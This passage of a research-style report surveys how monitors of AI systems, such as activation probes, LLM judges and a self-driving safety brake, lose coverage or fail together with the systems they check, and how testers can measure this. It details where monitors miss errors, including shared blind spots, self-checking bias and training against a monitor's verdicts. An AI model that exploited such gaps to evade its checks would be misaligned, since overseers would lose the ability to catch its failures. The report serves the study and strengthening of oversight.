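2. Fit a matrix A that converts the new activations into the old ones as closely as possible.
3. Apply the old probe to Ah instead of h.

Duan tried this on 216 cases, and it worked on all 111 that needed repair. The standard for success was lenient, since a repair only had to recover half the lost AUROC or raise it above 0.70. But the personal-information probes, which had lost 0.13–0.15 AUROC, returned almost exactly to their original level. The method requires access to the old model's activations. Someone also has to notice that the probe needs repair, which is a reason to re-test after every update.

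Fine-tuning would cause a common-cause failure if it made a model more willing to help with harmful requests and also weakened the probe that detects them. Duan measured only the probes, so the study cannot show whether both happened together. Earlier studies that Duan cites found that fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training. But the fine-tuning in Duan's study included training the model to refuse unsafe requests and remove personal information, so some of the updated models may have become safer as their probes got worse.

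Other researchers have found probes to be more durable. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), probes for harmful requests kept a similar AUROC on two successors of each base model, one trained for reasoning and one for chat, even though the best direction had rotated by up to 35°. As in the calculation above, a rotation of this size can leave the ranking almost intact. But a threshold chosen on one collection of prompts did not carry over to another, and on an independent collection the probes flagged 29–42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

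Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, moved probes between models trained separately by different companies. The individual numbers in two such models' activations do not correspond, so the researchers ran the same 300 to 600 reference texts through both models and described each new input by the angles between its activations and those of the reference texts. A probe that reads these angles can run on either model without retraining.

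On average, the transferred probes kept at least 85% of the above-chance AUROC that probes had on their original model. One test used labels based on whether another model judged the model's response unsafe. On one collection of prompts, the AUROC was 0.949 for probes on their original model and 0.864 after transfer. On newer models from other families, it ranged from 0.575 to 0.792, but these estimates are rough because the newer models gave very few unsafe responses.

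Probes tended to transfer worst to the least accurate models. On one set of trivia questions, Llama-3.2-3B was the least accurate model, and probes trained on each of the other models did little better than chance on it, while a probe trained on Llama-3.2-3B itself worked well. This resembles coupling across models, since transferred probes help least on the models that make the most errors. Accuracy was not the only factor, however. Probes trained on other models to predict whether a maths solution would be correct had an AUROC of about 0.52 on OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, compared with about 0.79 for probes trained on GPT-OSS-20B itself.

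It is also hard to predict from the activations alone which probes will transfer well. *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (2026) found that matching two models' activations more closely did not necessarily make a probe transfer better. The probes that transferred best were simple ones based on the difference between the two classes' average activations.

### Numerical settings

Even an unchanged model can produce slightly different activations for the same prompt. Computers round numbers, and the rounding depends on the number format and on how many prompts the computer processes at once. Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, measured the effect with 768 probes on three models. The probes classified film reviews as positive or negative and text messages as spam or not, so the study did not involve hazards. Khatri distinguishes three kinds of variation:

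- **Harmless variation** changes the activations but almost no decisions. When probes read the last token of the prompt, only 0.076% of their verdicts changed between settings.
- **Consequential variation** changes what the model writes. A tiny rounding difference can tip the choice between two almost equally likely words, and the text then continues differently. At the twentieth generated token, 12.9% of verdicts changed if the text had diverged, compared with 0.15% if it had not.
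- **Invalid variation** occurs when the number format cannot hold the activations. Gemma-3-4B exceeded the limit of one 16-bit format, which turned its deeper activations and all its outputs into the error value NaN ("not a number").

Consequential variation changed about as many of the probes' verdicts in one direction as in the other, so the probes did not get systematically worse and their average accuracy barely changed. At the twentieth token, 2.8% of verdicts were different, but accuracy changed by only 0.3 percentage points.

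Only invalid values (NaN, or "not a number") would disable the model and the monitor together. Under the usual rules of computer arithmetic, NaN is never greater than a threshold, so a probe that raises an alarm when w·h exceeds b would not raise one. Somebody would probably notice quickly, because the model's output would also be meaningless. A monitor can also check for NaN and raise an alarm when it finds it.

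### Do probes fail when the model is wrong?

Studies that train probes to detect a model's own wrong answers give better evidence about coupling, because they record when the model fails. A probe that detects a possible cause of failure may not detect the failure itself. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) found that probes detected corrupted information in chains of arithmetic almost perfectly, but gave no useful indication of whether the final answer was right.

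Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, examined two ways language models get facts wrong. A model may produce a plausible city when asked where an obscure person was born. It may also answer "Chicago" when asked where Barack Obama was born, because its training data often mention Obama and Chicago together. The same association produces the right answer when the model is asked where he once studied.

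The researchers sorted these errors by blocking the flow of information from the person's name to the answer. If this changed the model's prediction more than it did for an average correct answer, they counted the error as driven by association. On LLaMA-3-8B, detectors that used the model's internal signals distinguished the other errors from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.86–0.93, but the AUROC was only 0.48–0.69 for errors driven by association. The model produces these errors in much the same way as correct answers, so its activations are similar.

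This shared cause of failure probably makes the probe worse at detecting errors on famous subjects, where the model makes fewer errors. The model was wrong about 95% of the least-known subjects and 48% of the best-known ones, but association drove about 1% of the errors on the least-known subjects and 29% on the best-known. Errors on famous subjects could do more harm if people ask about those subjects more often or are less likely to check the answers, but the study did not measure harm.

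More direct evidence of coupling comes from Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*. They had two versions of Qwen3, a model that reasons at length before it answers, solve hard maths problems. To find out why an answer was wrong, they restarted the model from many points in its reasoning, usually 8 or 16 times each, and counted how often it reached the right answer. This gave three types of failure:

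- A **capability gap** is a problem on which the model had almost no chance of success from the start.
- A **fatal step** is a point partway through the reasoning after which the model almost never recovered.
- A **near miss** is a wrong answer from reasoning that the model could still have rescued at every point tested.

The researchers trained a probe to predict whether the final answer was right. It was well calibrated overall and had an AUROC of 0.81. On the larger model, however, it rated 81% of the answers with a fatal step as at least 50% likely to be right, compared with 47% of the near misses. Its miss rate for capability gaps was within two percentage points of its miss rate for fatal steps. The probe therefore had lower coverage on the problems where the model was most likely to fail, which is coupled failure as defined earlier.

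Differences such as the length of the reasoning and the difficulty of the problem did not fully explain the gap between fatal steps and near misses. After the researchers accounted for these differences, the gap was still 12.5 percentage points on the larger model, but only 3.7 on the smaller one.

A second probe read the same activations but tended to reverse this pattern, giving lower scores to answers with a fatal step than to near misses. The researchers had trained it partly on how often the restarts succeeded. The two probes also differed in other ways, so the training labels may not fully explain the reversal. Still, engineers may be able to reduce coupling by training a probe differently, without changing the model.

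A probe can detect the right answer when the model gives a wrong one. Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026), in *Legible Failures*, gave 16 models prompts that paired eight nouns with eight action words at random. Each prompt then had some meaningless text, followed by a question about which action belonged to one of the nouns. When a model answered wrongly, a probe on its activations still picked the right action about 32% of the time on average, compared with 12.5% for a random choice among the eight.

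The researchers turned this into a monitor that compares the probe's answer with the model's. If the two agree, the score is the probe's confidence, and if they disagree, the score is the negative of that confidence. For example, if the probe gives a different answer with 80% confidence, the score is −0.8. These scores separated right answers from wrong ones better than the model's own confidence did, with an AUROC 0.079 higher on average. The probe's confidence without the comparison gave no measurable advantage, because the probe can assign high confidence to the right answer while the model gives a wrong one.

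The probes also kept their advantage under distribution shift. On six models, the researchers froze the probes and changed the vocabulary, the intervening text or its amount. The probes still beat the model's own confidence on every model under each change, by an average of 0.100, compared with 0.120 on familiar data. With two changes at once, they kept an advantage on five of the six models. This shows only that the probe remained the better of the two monitors, since both can get worse under shift. On familiar data, a simpler measure based on how widely the model spread its probability over the possible answers was nearly as good as the probe.

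In this experiment the prompt always contained the right answer, so the activations could contain it too. The probes recovered it less often from models that were worse at the task, and on three of the 16 models the monitor did worse than the model's own confidence. A false fact learned in training is a harder case. If the model's activations contain nothing that conflicts with "Chicago", a probe cannot detect the error.

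## Language models that check other language models

A second language model might catch a false fact that a probe on the first model misses, because another company may have trained it on different data. Companies use language models to grade other models' answers, provide feedback during training and monitor models in use. These models are cheaper and faster than human checkers, and they can read almost any kind of text.

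The risk is false agreement, in which both models accept the same false claim and no disagreement reveals it.

### Why models share mistakes

Models from different companies learn from much of the same public internet, so a misconception that many websites repeat can end up in all of them. Nearly all large models also use the same basic design, the transformer, and companies usually train them further on people's ratings of their answers, which may give them similar habits. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) lists these as possible reasons for similar errors but does not separate their effects.

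Some questions may also be hard for every model, just as some demands were hard for every programmer in Eckhardt and Lee's theory, but the evidence is mixed. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) found that models were only slightly more similar on harder questions. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models judged how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other, and their verdicts were compared with the majority view of 100 people. The panel did much worse than nine independent judges would have. Differences in difficulty, measured by how much people disagreed, explained only 13–34% of the shortfall. This may understate the role of difficulty, because the pairs that people disagree about are not necessarily the ones that are hard for models.

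### How often models give the same wrong answer

Two accurate models agree on most questions because both are right. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures how often two models choose the same wrong option when both are wrong. Across 71 models and 14,042 questions with four options each, this happened 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if models chose at random among the three wrong options. In a second collection of 349 models and 12,032 questions, most with ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

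The researchers then estimated how much each characteristic of a pair adds to this agreement, holding the others constant. The table gives the increase in percentage points.

| | 71 models | 349 models |
|---|---|---|
| Same company | 2.2 | 6.6 |
| Same base architecture | Not available | 7.6 |
| Both models one standard deviation more accurate than average | 13.6 | 5.0 |

Choosing models from different companies therefore removes only a small part of the overlap, and choosing the two most accurate models tends to increase it. Kim and colleagues note the complication that some wrong answers are closer to the truth than others, and that better models may give those more often.

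Two models can give the same wrong answer less often even as their mistakes become more similar. Suppose each model is wrong on 20% of questions, they fail independently, and when both are wrong they give the same answer 60% of the time. They then give the same wrong answer on 2.4% of all questions. If both error rates fall to 5% and the models give the same answer in 90% of their joint failures, that figure falls to about 0.2%.

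Goel and colleagues use a measure that also counts agreement on right answers but subtracts what accuracy alone would produce:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Two models that are each right on 90% of four-option questions would agree on 81.3% of them by chance. If they actually agree on 90%, their similarity is 0.46. A similarity of 0 means they agree no more than independent models of the same accuracy would. The full version of the measure uses the probability each model gives to every option, so it also reflects differences in confidence.

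They applied this measure to 130 models, comparing each one with models of similar accuracy from other developers. More capable models made more similar mistakes. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. Results from a few models with a different architecture, Mamba, gave little evidence that changing the architecture alone would reverse it. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the trend may have changed since.

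### What a correlation between forecasts measures

Spiro asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting website Metaculus, all with known outcomes. A model's error on each question was its probability of yes minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, or 0.78 excluding questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training. Spiro contrasts this with a typical range of 0.1–0.3 for human forecasters.

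The 0.77 probably overstates how much the models' mistakes have in common. Both errors are measured against the same outcome, so they rise and fall together even if the forecasters share no misconception. Suppose two forecasters know nothing and give answers that scatter independently around 50%, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. If half of the events happen, their errors have a correlation of 0.96.

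The direction of the errors is better evidence of a shared bias. All three models overestimated the chance of a "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, so asking a second model would do little to correct the bias.

### Outputs, probes and model families

Gorbett and colleagues avoid the problem of the shared outcome by calculating correlations only over false claims. They tested 15 open models from five families, such as Llama and Qwen, on five datasets. They read each model's verdict both from the probability it gave to answering "Yes" when asked whether a claim was true and from a linear probe on its activations. They then counted how often both models in a pair accepted a false claim.

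The models output "Yes" too often, which produced false agreement on 30.2% of false claims. To compare the methods fairly, the researchers moved each model's threshold so that its output accepted as many claims as its probe did. The table gives the adjusted results. The joint-error formula splits false agreement into the part that independent errors would produce and the part that correlation adds.

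| | Outputs | Probes |
|---|---|---|
| **False agreement** | 13.3% | 9.1% |
| Part expected from independent errors | 9.3% | 5.4% |
| Part added by correlation | 4.0% | 3.7% |
| **Correlation between errors** | 0.25 | 0.28 |

Nearly all of the improvement came because the probes were more accurate. Their errors were at least as correlated as the outputs' errors. A second type of probe, fitted by logistic regression, gave similar results. False agreement fell from 14.5% to 8.8%, while the part due to correlation rose slightly.

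The probes had an advantage in this comparison because the researchers trained them on labelled claims but did not use labels to improve the outputs. The benefit also varied by dataset. Probes cut false agreement from 21.0% to 10.2% on a dataset of popular misconceptions, but made no difference on a collection of simple factual statements.

Pairing models from different families made their errors less correlated. With the probes in the table, the correlation fell from 0.36 within families to 0.26 across them, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With the logistic probes, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, but false agreement rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

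Part of the explanation is that two of the families contained only one model each. Those models could appear only in mixed pairs, and they were less accurate than average. When the researchers left them out, false agreement with the logistic probes was 8.4% for both kinds of pair. With the other probes, mixed pairs kept an advantage of about one percentage point, but that advantage was no longer clear among models of similar size. False agreement in individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so an engineer would learn far more by measuring a particular pair than by checking which companies made the models.

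### Is a correlated check worthless?

It is tempting to conclude from these results that one language model cannot usefully check another. The argument goes like this:

1. A check is useful only if it catches errors that the first model makes.
2. The checker's errors are correlated with the first model's errors.
3. The checker is therefore more likely than usual to miss a claim that the first model gets wrong.
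4. The check is therefore worthless.

The third step, which describes coupled failure, follows from the second. But the fourth step doesn't follow, because a checker that misses more errors than usual can still catch many of them. In Gorbett and colleagues' tests, disagreement exposed 43% of the more accurate probe's errors on average, or 39% with logistic probes.

The calculation below uses the correlations measured within and across model families. It assumes that the first model accepts 20% of false claims, and it uses invented error rates for the checkers.

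| Checker | False claims it accepts | Correlation with the first model | False agreement | First model's errors it catches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same family, equally accurate | 20% | 0.36 | 9.8% | 51% |
| Other family, equally accurate | 20% | 0.26 | 8.2% | 59% |
| Other family, less accurate | 30% | 0.26 | 10.8% | 46% |
| Same family, more accurate | 10% | 0.36 | 6.3% | 68% |
| Fully independent, very inaccurate | 49% | 0 | 9.8% | 51% |

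If two checkers are equally accurate, the less correlated one is better. But a checker from another family loses its advantage if it accepts more than 26% of false claims instead of 20%. The more accurate same-family checker outperforms both checkers from other families, despite its higher correlation.

Full independence would help much more. An independent checker could accept 49% of false claims and still match the equally accurate related model. A coin toss would do about as well on this measure, because it is independent of every model and rejects half of all false claims, but it also rejects half of all true ones. A checker that rejects right answers as often as wrong ones is useless, whatever its correlation with the model it checks, so comparisons of checkers need to count false alarms too.

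Adding more checkers has the same limits. Kohli estimates how many independent votes a panel of n judges is worth with the formula n / (1 + (n − 1)r), where r is the average correlation between their errors. Nine judges with a correlation of 0.39 are worth about 2.2 independent votes, and adding judges with the same correlation could not raise that above 2.6. On one of the datasets, the best single judge was right on 84.2% of items and the panel's majority on 77.7%. Keeping only the best judge from each of the seven model families reduced the panel's worth to 1.9 votes, because the most accurate models tended to fail on the same items.

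The panel's disagreements were still informative. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. When at least one dissented, the majority was wrong 36.9% of the time, so a person reviewing split verdicts would find errors four times as often as one reviewing unanimous verdicts. But independent judges would have been unanimously wrong only about 0.02% of the time, so treating unanimity as proof would be a serious mistake. Some of the verdicts counted as errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences.

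Correlations between pairs of models can also understate how often a whole group fails together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 were wrong on 17 of 330 maths problems, or 5.2%, whereas a statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. The estimate is rough because there were only 17 such problems, and a few mistakes in the answer key would also make every model appear wrong. No vote among these models could have produced the right answer to those problems. A monitor that raises an alarm when models disagree might still have caught some of the errors, if the models gave different wrong answers.

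### Checking a model's own answers

In Gorbett and colleagues' study, both models judged claims from fixed datasets. In practice, a checker more often judges an answer that another model has just written. The first model treated its wrong answers as plausible, and a checker with similar tendencies may accept them. The two models' errors could therefore overlap more than they do on fixed claims, as the researchers point out.

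In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) studied language models checking other models' answers, using 37 models and nine sets of problems. They measured the benefit of checking as the accuracy of the accepted answers minus the accuracy of all answers. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time and the checker accepts 90% of its right answers. If the checker also accepts 40% of the wrong ones, 77% of the accepted answers are right, a gain of 17 percentage points. If it accepts 70% of the wrong ones, the gain is only 6 points.

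Checkers from other model families generally gave the largest gains, and models checking their own answers gave the smallest. Checkers accepted more wrong answers when their own solutions more closely resembled the solver's. Models that were better at solving problems accepted more of their own wrong answers, but slightly fewer of those from other families. One possible reason for the small gains from self-checking is that newer reasoning models already check their work while solving a problem.

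These findings don't contradict the small effect of family on fixed claims, because the two studies used different models, tasks and measures. But they mean a low rate of false agreement on fixed claims is weak evidence of how well a checker will handle another model's answers.

Goel and colleagues found a similar bias when nine models graded written answers from 39 models without an answer key: judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct, but only 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's. But on multiple-choice versions of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B was right 41% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B 51%. After the researchers accounted for accuracy, the correlation between similarity and marks was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. This doesn't prove that similarity caused the higher marks, since nobody has found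 a way to make a model less similar without also changing its abilities.

*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that models overlook their own errors. Six fairly small models answered questions about medical images, then each judged wrong answers from all six without being told which model had written them. The odds that a model accepted a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher when the answer was its own. At those odds, a model that accepts half of the other models' errors would accept 70–90% of its own.

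In ordinary self-checking, the models accepted 71% of their wrong answers, and 48.5% of all their verdicts were wrong, which makes the check nearly worthless. Hiding the proposed answer and asking the model to solve the problem again helped little, because the model repeated the same error, or one compatible with it, 79% of the time.

Asking a model the same question repeatedly can also make an error look more certain. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analyzed tests in which GPT-4.1 answered difficult science questions 50 times each. When at least 80% of its answers to a question agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time. A smaller, exploratory comparison found that GPT and Claude models also shared confident wrong answers more often than by chance, so checking with a second company's model would not have exposed all of these errors.

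How much a checker can help depends on the type of task. Lu and colleagues found that checking helped more with mathematics and logic puzzles than with questions that depend on factual knowledge. For example, checking where an obscure person was born requires the same fact as answering the question. If both models learned the same wrong birthplace, the checker will accept it.

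## How improving a system can weaken its monitor

Developers usually keep training a system after they have chosen a monitor for it. Activation probes can lose coverage because further training changes the model's activations. A monitor that doesn't read the system's internals, such as an automatic brake with its own sensor, avoids that problem, but its coverage can still fall when the system improves.

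The cause is a selection effect. Training tends to remove the failures that are easy to fix. If those are also the ones the monitor used to catch, the remaining failures are harder to detect on average. The monitor then catches a smaller share of failures, even though the monitor itself has not changed.

The failures that training removes are often the ones the monitor would have caught. Common failures give the system many examples to learn from, and the monitor's designers are most likely to have planned for them. A stationary car straight ahead, for example, is an obvious hazard for both a driving program and an automatic brake. If training instead removed the failures that the monitor missed, the monitor's coverage would rise.

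### An example with three kinds of failure

The table below uses invented numbers to show a self-driving car's failures over a fixed distance, before training and after two different courses of training. A failure is an action that would cause a crash if the monitor did not brake. The monitor never changes, so its catch rate for each kind of failure stays the same.

| Failure | Share the monitor catches | Before training | After training A | After training B |
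|---|---|---|---|---|
| Braking late behind a slower car | 95% | 800 | 100 | 100 |
| Drifting towards a parked car | 80% | 150 | 60 | 60 |
| Turning across the path of a fast car | 10% | 50 | 40 | 150 |
| **All failures** | | 1,000 | 200 | 310 |
| **Failures the monitor misses** | | 115 | 53 | 152 |
| **Coverage** | | 88.5% | 73.5% | 51.0% |

Training A makes every kind of failure rarer. Coverage falls by 15 percentage points because late braking, which the monitor nearly always catches, now makes up half of the failures instead of four-fifths. The car is still safer, with 53 crashes instead of 115, but a developer who assumed coverage was still 88.5% would expect only 23 crashes.

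Training B also makes the car drive much better without a monitor, reducing its failures from 1,000 to 310. However, the car gets worse at turning across traffic, perhaps because it drives more boldly, and the monitor misses nearly all of those failures. With the monitor, the car crashes 152 times, about a third more often than before training.

If the three situations are equally common, the covariance between the car's failures and the monitor's misses is negative before training, because the car fails most where the monitor is best. After training B, the covariance is positive, so training has introduced coupled failure.

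### When improvement still lowers the total risk

Let r be the rate at which the system fails without a monitor, and c the monitor's coverage. Undetected failures then occur at the rate r(1 − c). If training changes these values to r′ and c′, the total risk falls when

r′(1 − c′) < r(1 − c), or equivalently (1 − c′)/(1 − c) < r/r′.

Training therefore lowers the risk as long as it reduces failures by a larger factor than it increases the monitor's miss rate. Training A divides failures by 5 and multiplies the miss rate by 2.3, so the risk falls. Training B divides failures by 3.2 but multiplies the miss rate by 4.3, so the risk rises. The formula treats all undetected failures as equally harmful and ignores harm from false alarms.

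Counting undetected failures gives the same condition in another form. If there are U before training, and training removes F and adds N, then U − F + N remain, so the risk falls if F is greater than N. Removing failures that the monitor catches lowers coverage but doesn't change the number of undetected failures. If a system has only one failure left and the monitor can't detect it, coverage is zero, but the system may be far safer than its predecessor.

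Selection alone therefore cannot increase the total risk. The risk rises only if new undetected failures appear or old ones become more frequent. Popov and Strigini write that the only improvements sure in advance to help are those that correct the system's failures on some demands without making it fail on any it used to get right.

Even this guarantee holds only if the system's remaining wrong outputs stay as easy to detect as before. Retraining might replace an absurd answer that the monitor caught with a plausible but still wrong answer to the same demand, which the monitor misses. Developers of neural networks can rarely rule this out, because training adjusts weights that affect the network's behaviour on many inputs.

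### The driving simulation

In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) looked for the effect in a simulated city. They tested a shortcut for assessing self-driving cars, which is to measure the monitor's coverage once, then multiply its miss rate by the rate at which each new version of the driving software creates hazards. This would save a lot of testing, because developers change the software often and the cars have to be so safe that road tests alone cannot prove they are safe enough.

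The controller, which drove the car, was a single neural network that learned by trial and error. The monitor was a program that used no machine learning. It tracked nearby objects and estimated their relative speed with a laser scanner, which the controller did not use. If the car came too close to an obstacle to stop safely, the monitor applied the brakes. Separating the monitor from the controller in this way follows recommended engineering practice.

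The researchers saved the controller at five points in its training (checkpoints C1 to C5). They tested each checkpoint on 2,400 scenarios, which combined 150 trips, four levels of traffic and four sets of random events. The default traffic level had 30 pedestrians and 15 vehicles, and the other three doubled the pedestrians, the vehicles or both.

Each scenario involved a pair of runs:

1. The controller drove without the monitor until it crashed or reached its destination, while the researchers recorded its actions.
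2. The simulator replayed the run exactly with the monitor switched on but unable to brake. Any alert at this stage counted as a false alarm.
3. Two seconds before the recorded crash, the monitor gained control of the brakes. If the car then avoided the crash, the monitor had succeeded. If not, the crash counted as a miss.

The two seconds took into account the car's top speed of 50 km/h, the reaction time and the braking distance. Ferreira and colleagues describe earlier research that also compared driving scenarios with and without a monitor. Replaying the recorded actions adds a safeguard against early false alarms. If the monitor could brake at any time, a false alarm might delay the car so that it never met the hazard, and the test would not show whether the monitor could have handled it.

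Each cell below gives the results for C1, C2 and C5, in that order.

| Traffic | Crashes per km without the monitor | Coverage | Crashes per km with the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.95, 0.50, 0.29 | 76%, 76%, 57% | 0.228, 0.120, 0.125 |
| Twice the pedestrians | 0.95, 0.48, 0.32 | 73%, 73%, 54% | 0.257, 0.130, 0.147 |
| Twice the vehicles | 0.96, 0.69, 0.51 | 71%, 75%, 60% | 0.278, 0.173, 0.204 |
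| Twice both | 0.97, 0.74, 0.55 | 73%, 74%, 60% | 0.262, 0.192, 0.220 |

With twice the vehicles, C5 on its own crashed 26% less often per kilometre than C2. When both had the monitor, C5 crashed 18% more often, because the monitor's coverage fell from 75% for C2 to 60% for C5. By the condition above, coverage needed to stay above 66% for the total risk to fall.

A developer who measured coverage with C2 and assumed it also applied to C5 would have predicted 0.107 crashes per kilometre, averaged over the four levels of traffic. The actual figure was 0.174, so the prediction would have been 39% too low.

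The same table contains a counter-example. Between C1 and C5, coverage fell at every level of traffic, but the monitored car's crash rate also fell, by 16% to 45%. C1 drove so badly that C5's better driving outweighed the loss of coverage. The monitor also reduced crashes with every controller, including C5.

C3 and C4 show that more training can lower or raise coverage. C3 drove worse than C2, and coverage fell at every level of traffic, so coverage can fall even when driving does not improve. In default traffic, C4 drove better than C3, and coverage rose from 69% to 72%. With twice the vehicles, C4 drove slightly worse than C3 but crashed slightly less often with the monitor.

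### How far the result extends

Coverage fell by 14 to 19 percentage points between C2 and C5, which is too much to be plausibly explained by sampling error. Each level of traffic had 600 scenarios. If nearly all of them ended in a crash, the standard error of each coverage figure would be about two points.

The increase in the monitored car's crash rate is less certain. With twice the vehicles, even if each controller had 600 crashes, the comparison would be between about 150 misses and 240, and a rough calculation puts the 18% difference at only 1.6 standard errors. The rate rose at all four traffic levels, which makes chance less likely, but the rise in default traffic is so small that rounding in the published figures could explain it.

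C5 must also have had some kinds of undetected crash that C2 had less often or not at all, since selection alone cannot raise the total number of undetected crashes. C5 may have learned new habits that the monitor could not handle. Because each run ended at the first crash, it may also have survived long enough to reach situations that C2 never met.

Terrosi and colleagues present the result as proof that the effect can occur, not as evidence of how often it does. Their car was immature and crashed far more often than any real product could, which gave them many crashes to count. All five checkpoints came from one training run, so another run might show a different pattern. They also didn't weight crashes by severity, although hitting a fence at 10 km/h is much less serious than hitting pedestrians at 50 km/h.

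The simulation also left out accidents that the monitor causes. A controller might learn bold manoeuvres that it could complete safely but that make the monitor brake hard, causing another car to hit the vehicle from behind. The total risk could then rise even if coverage stayed the same. The simulation may therefore overstate how well the monitor would work on a real road.

### Evidence from other systems

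A similar pattern appears when language models check one another's work. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models solve problems and judge one another's solutions. As a checker, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong maths solutions by Llama-3.1-8B, a weak model, but only 17% of those by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. The researchers compared models on problems that all of them sometimes got wrong, so the difference was not due to the stronger models failing on different problems.

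Weaker models more often contradicted themselves or made other obvious mistakes. Stronger models tended to make an early mistake, such as overlooking a case, and then reason consistently from it. The checker's miss rate was 2.6 times as high for Qwen3-32B as for Llama-3.1-8B, so Qwen would produce fewer undetected errors only if it made less than 39% as many errors in total.

In another comparison, the stronger model stayed ahead. On 181 fairly easy maths problems, Gemma2-27B's share of right answers was 10.3 percentage points higher than Gemma2-9B's. After GPT-4o rejected the answers it judged wrong, the lead shrank to 2.5 points. These comparisons are between different models, whereas the driving study followed one model through its training.

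Confidence scores do not consistently get better or worse as classifiers become more accurate. *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv, 2023) compared the accuracy of 523 image classifiers with how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, as measured by AUROC. Within a family of networks of the same design, the two were strongly correlated, but the direction depended on the family. The larger, more accurate networks had a higher AUROC in one family and a lower one in another. However, a confidence score changes along with the classifier, so this result is weaker evidence about a monitor that stays fixed.

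Galil and colleagues also discuss an artificial case whose reverse isolates the selection effect. Suppose a developer corrects the wrong answers with the lowest confidence and leaves every confidence score unchanged. The remaining errors have higher confidence, so the AUROC falls. A rule that rejects low-confidence answers was already rejecting the ones the developer corrected, so it accepts exactly as many errors as before, but some of the answers it rejects are now right. The researchers doubt that real classifiers behave this way, because changing an answer would normally change its confidence too.

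Improvement can also make the remaining errors milder. *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (2024) sorted image classifiers' mistakes into minor or explainable ones, and severe ones with no evident explanation. More accurate models made fewer errors, and a smaller share of them were severe. If the same holds for the errors a monitor misses, expected harm could fall even if the number of missed errors does not. But "severe" here describes how badly the model misclassified an image, which may have little to do with the harm that follows.

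*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make the most capable language models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. Selection is only one possible reason for this decline.

Training a system on its monitor's verdicts can weaken the monitor further, because the system gains from any error the monitor accepts, whether or not the error is easy to fix. *Odds Law* (2026) shows in a mathematical model that this training can make a fixed checker lose its ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. A sound proof checker resists this because it accepts only valid proofs, however the system was trained.

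## How to find out whether a monitor fails together with its system

Training can change a monitor's coverage even when nobody touches the monitor, so a measurement of coverage applies only to the versions of the system and monitor that took part in it. A tester can measure coverage and look for coupled failure in six steps:

1. Define the hazards, a scale of severity and the types of shift to examine, before seeing any of the monitor's verdicts.
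2. Collect cases in which the system fails, from sources that don't depend on the monitor.
3. Sort these cases by severity and type of shift.
4. Find the share of each group on which the monitor raises an alarm in time. If its alarms would stop the system and hide the outcome, use paired runs like those in the driving simulation.
5. Find how often the monitor misses comparable hazards that the system handles safely.
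6. Compare the number of joint failures with the number that independence predicts.

The last two steps work directly only when the hazard is in the input, such as a harmful request. A monitor that checks outputs has nothing to detect when the output is right, so its tester must instead check whether coverage is lower in groups of demands where the system fails more often.

Hazards found only through a monitor's own alarms can't be used to measure its coverage, because the monitor caught all of them. Suppose a monitor flags 500 of 100,000 conversations, and reviewers confirm 200 real hazards. To estimate how many it missed, reviewers also have to read some of the other 99,500. If they read 2,000 of these at random and find four hazards, the monitor probably missed about 199 in total, so its coverage is about 50%. Because four is a small count, the true coverage could plausibly be anywhere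 between 28% and 79%.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical test, a tester sends 1,000 harmful requests to a chatbot. The chatbot fails if it complies, and the monitor fails if it raises no alert. The tester therefore has to label each response as well as each request.

| | Monitor silent | Monitor raises an alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Chatbot complies** | 31 | 49 | 80 |
| **Chatbot refuses** | 109 | 811 | 920 |
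| **Total** | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

The monitor catches 86% of all the requests but only 49 of the 80 on which the system fails, a coverage of 61%. If the two failed independently, both would fail on about 80 × 140/1,000 = 11.2 requests. Both actually fail on 31. Chance would move the count by only about three in either direction, so it doesn't explain the difference.

The correlation between the two kinds of failure is

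ρ = (31 × 811 − 49 × 109) / √(80 × 920 × 140 × 860) = 0.21.

The standard large-sample formula gives this estimate a standard error of 0.043, and therefore a 95% interval from 0.13 to 0.30. The interval for coverage is wide, from 50% to 71%, because coverage depends on only 80 of the 1,000 requests.

Now suppose that 200 of the requests were disguised as fiction and the other 800 were plain.

| | Requests | Chatbot complies | Monitor silent | Both fail | Both fail if independent | Coverage |
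|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disguised | 200 | 60 | 100 | 30 | 30 | 50% |
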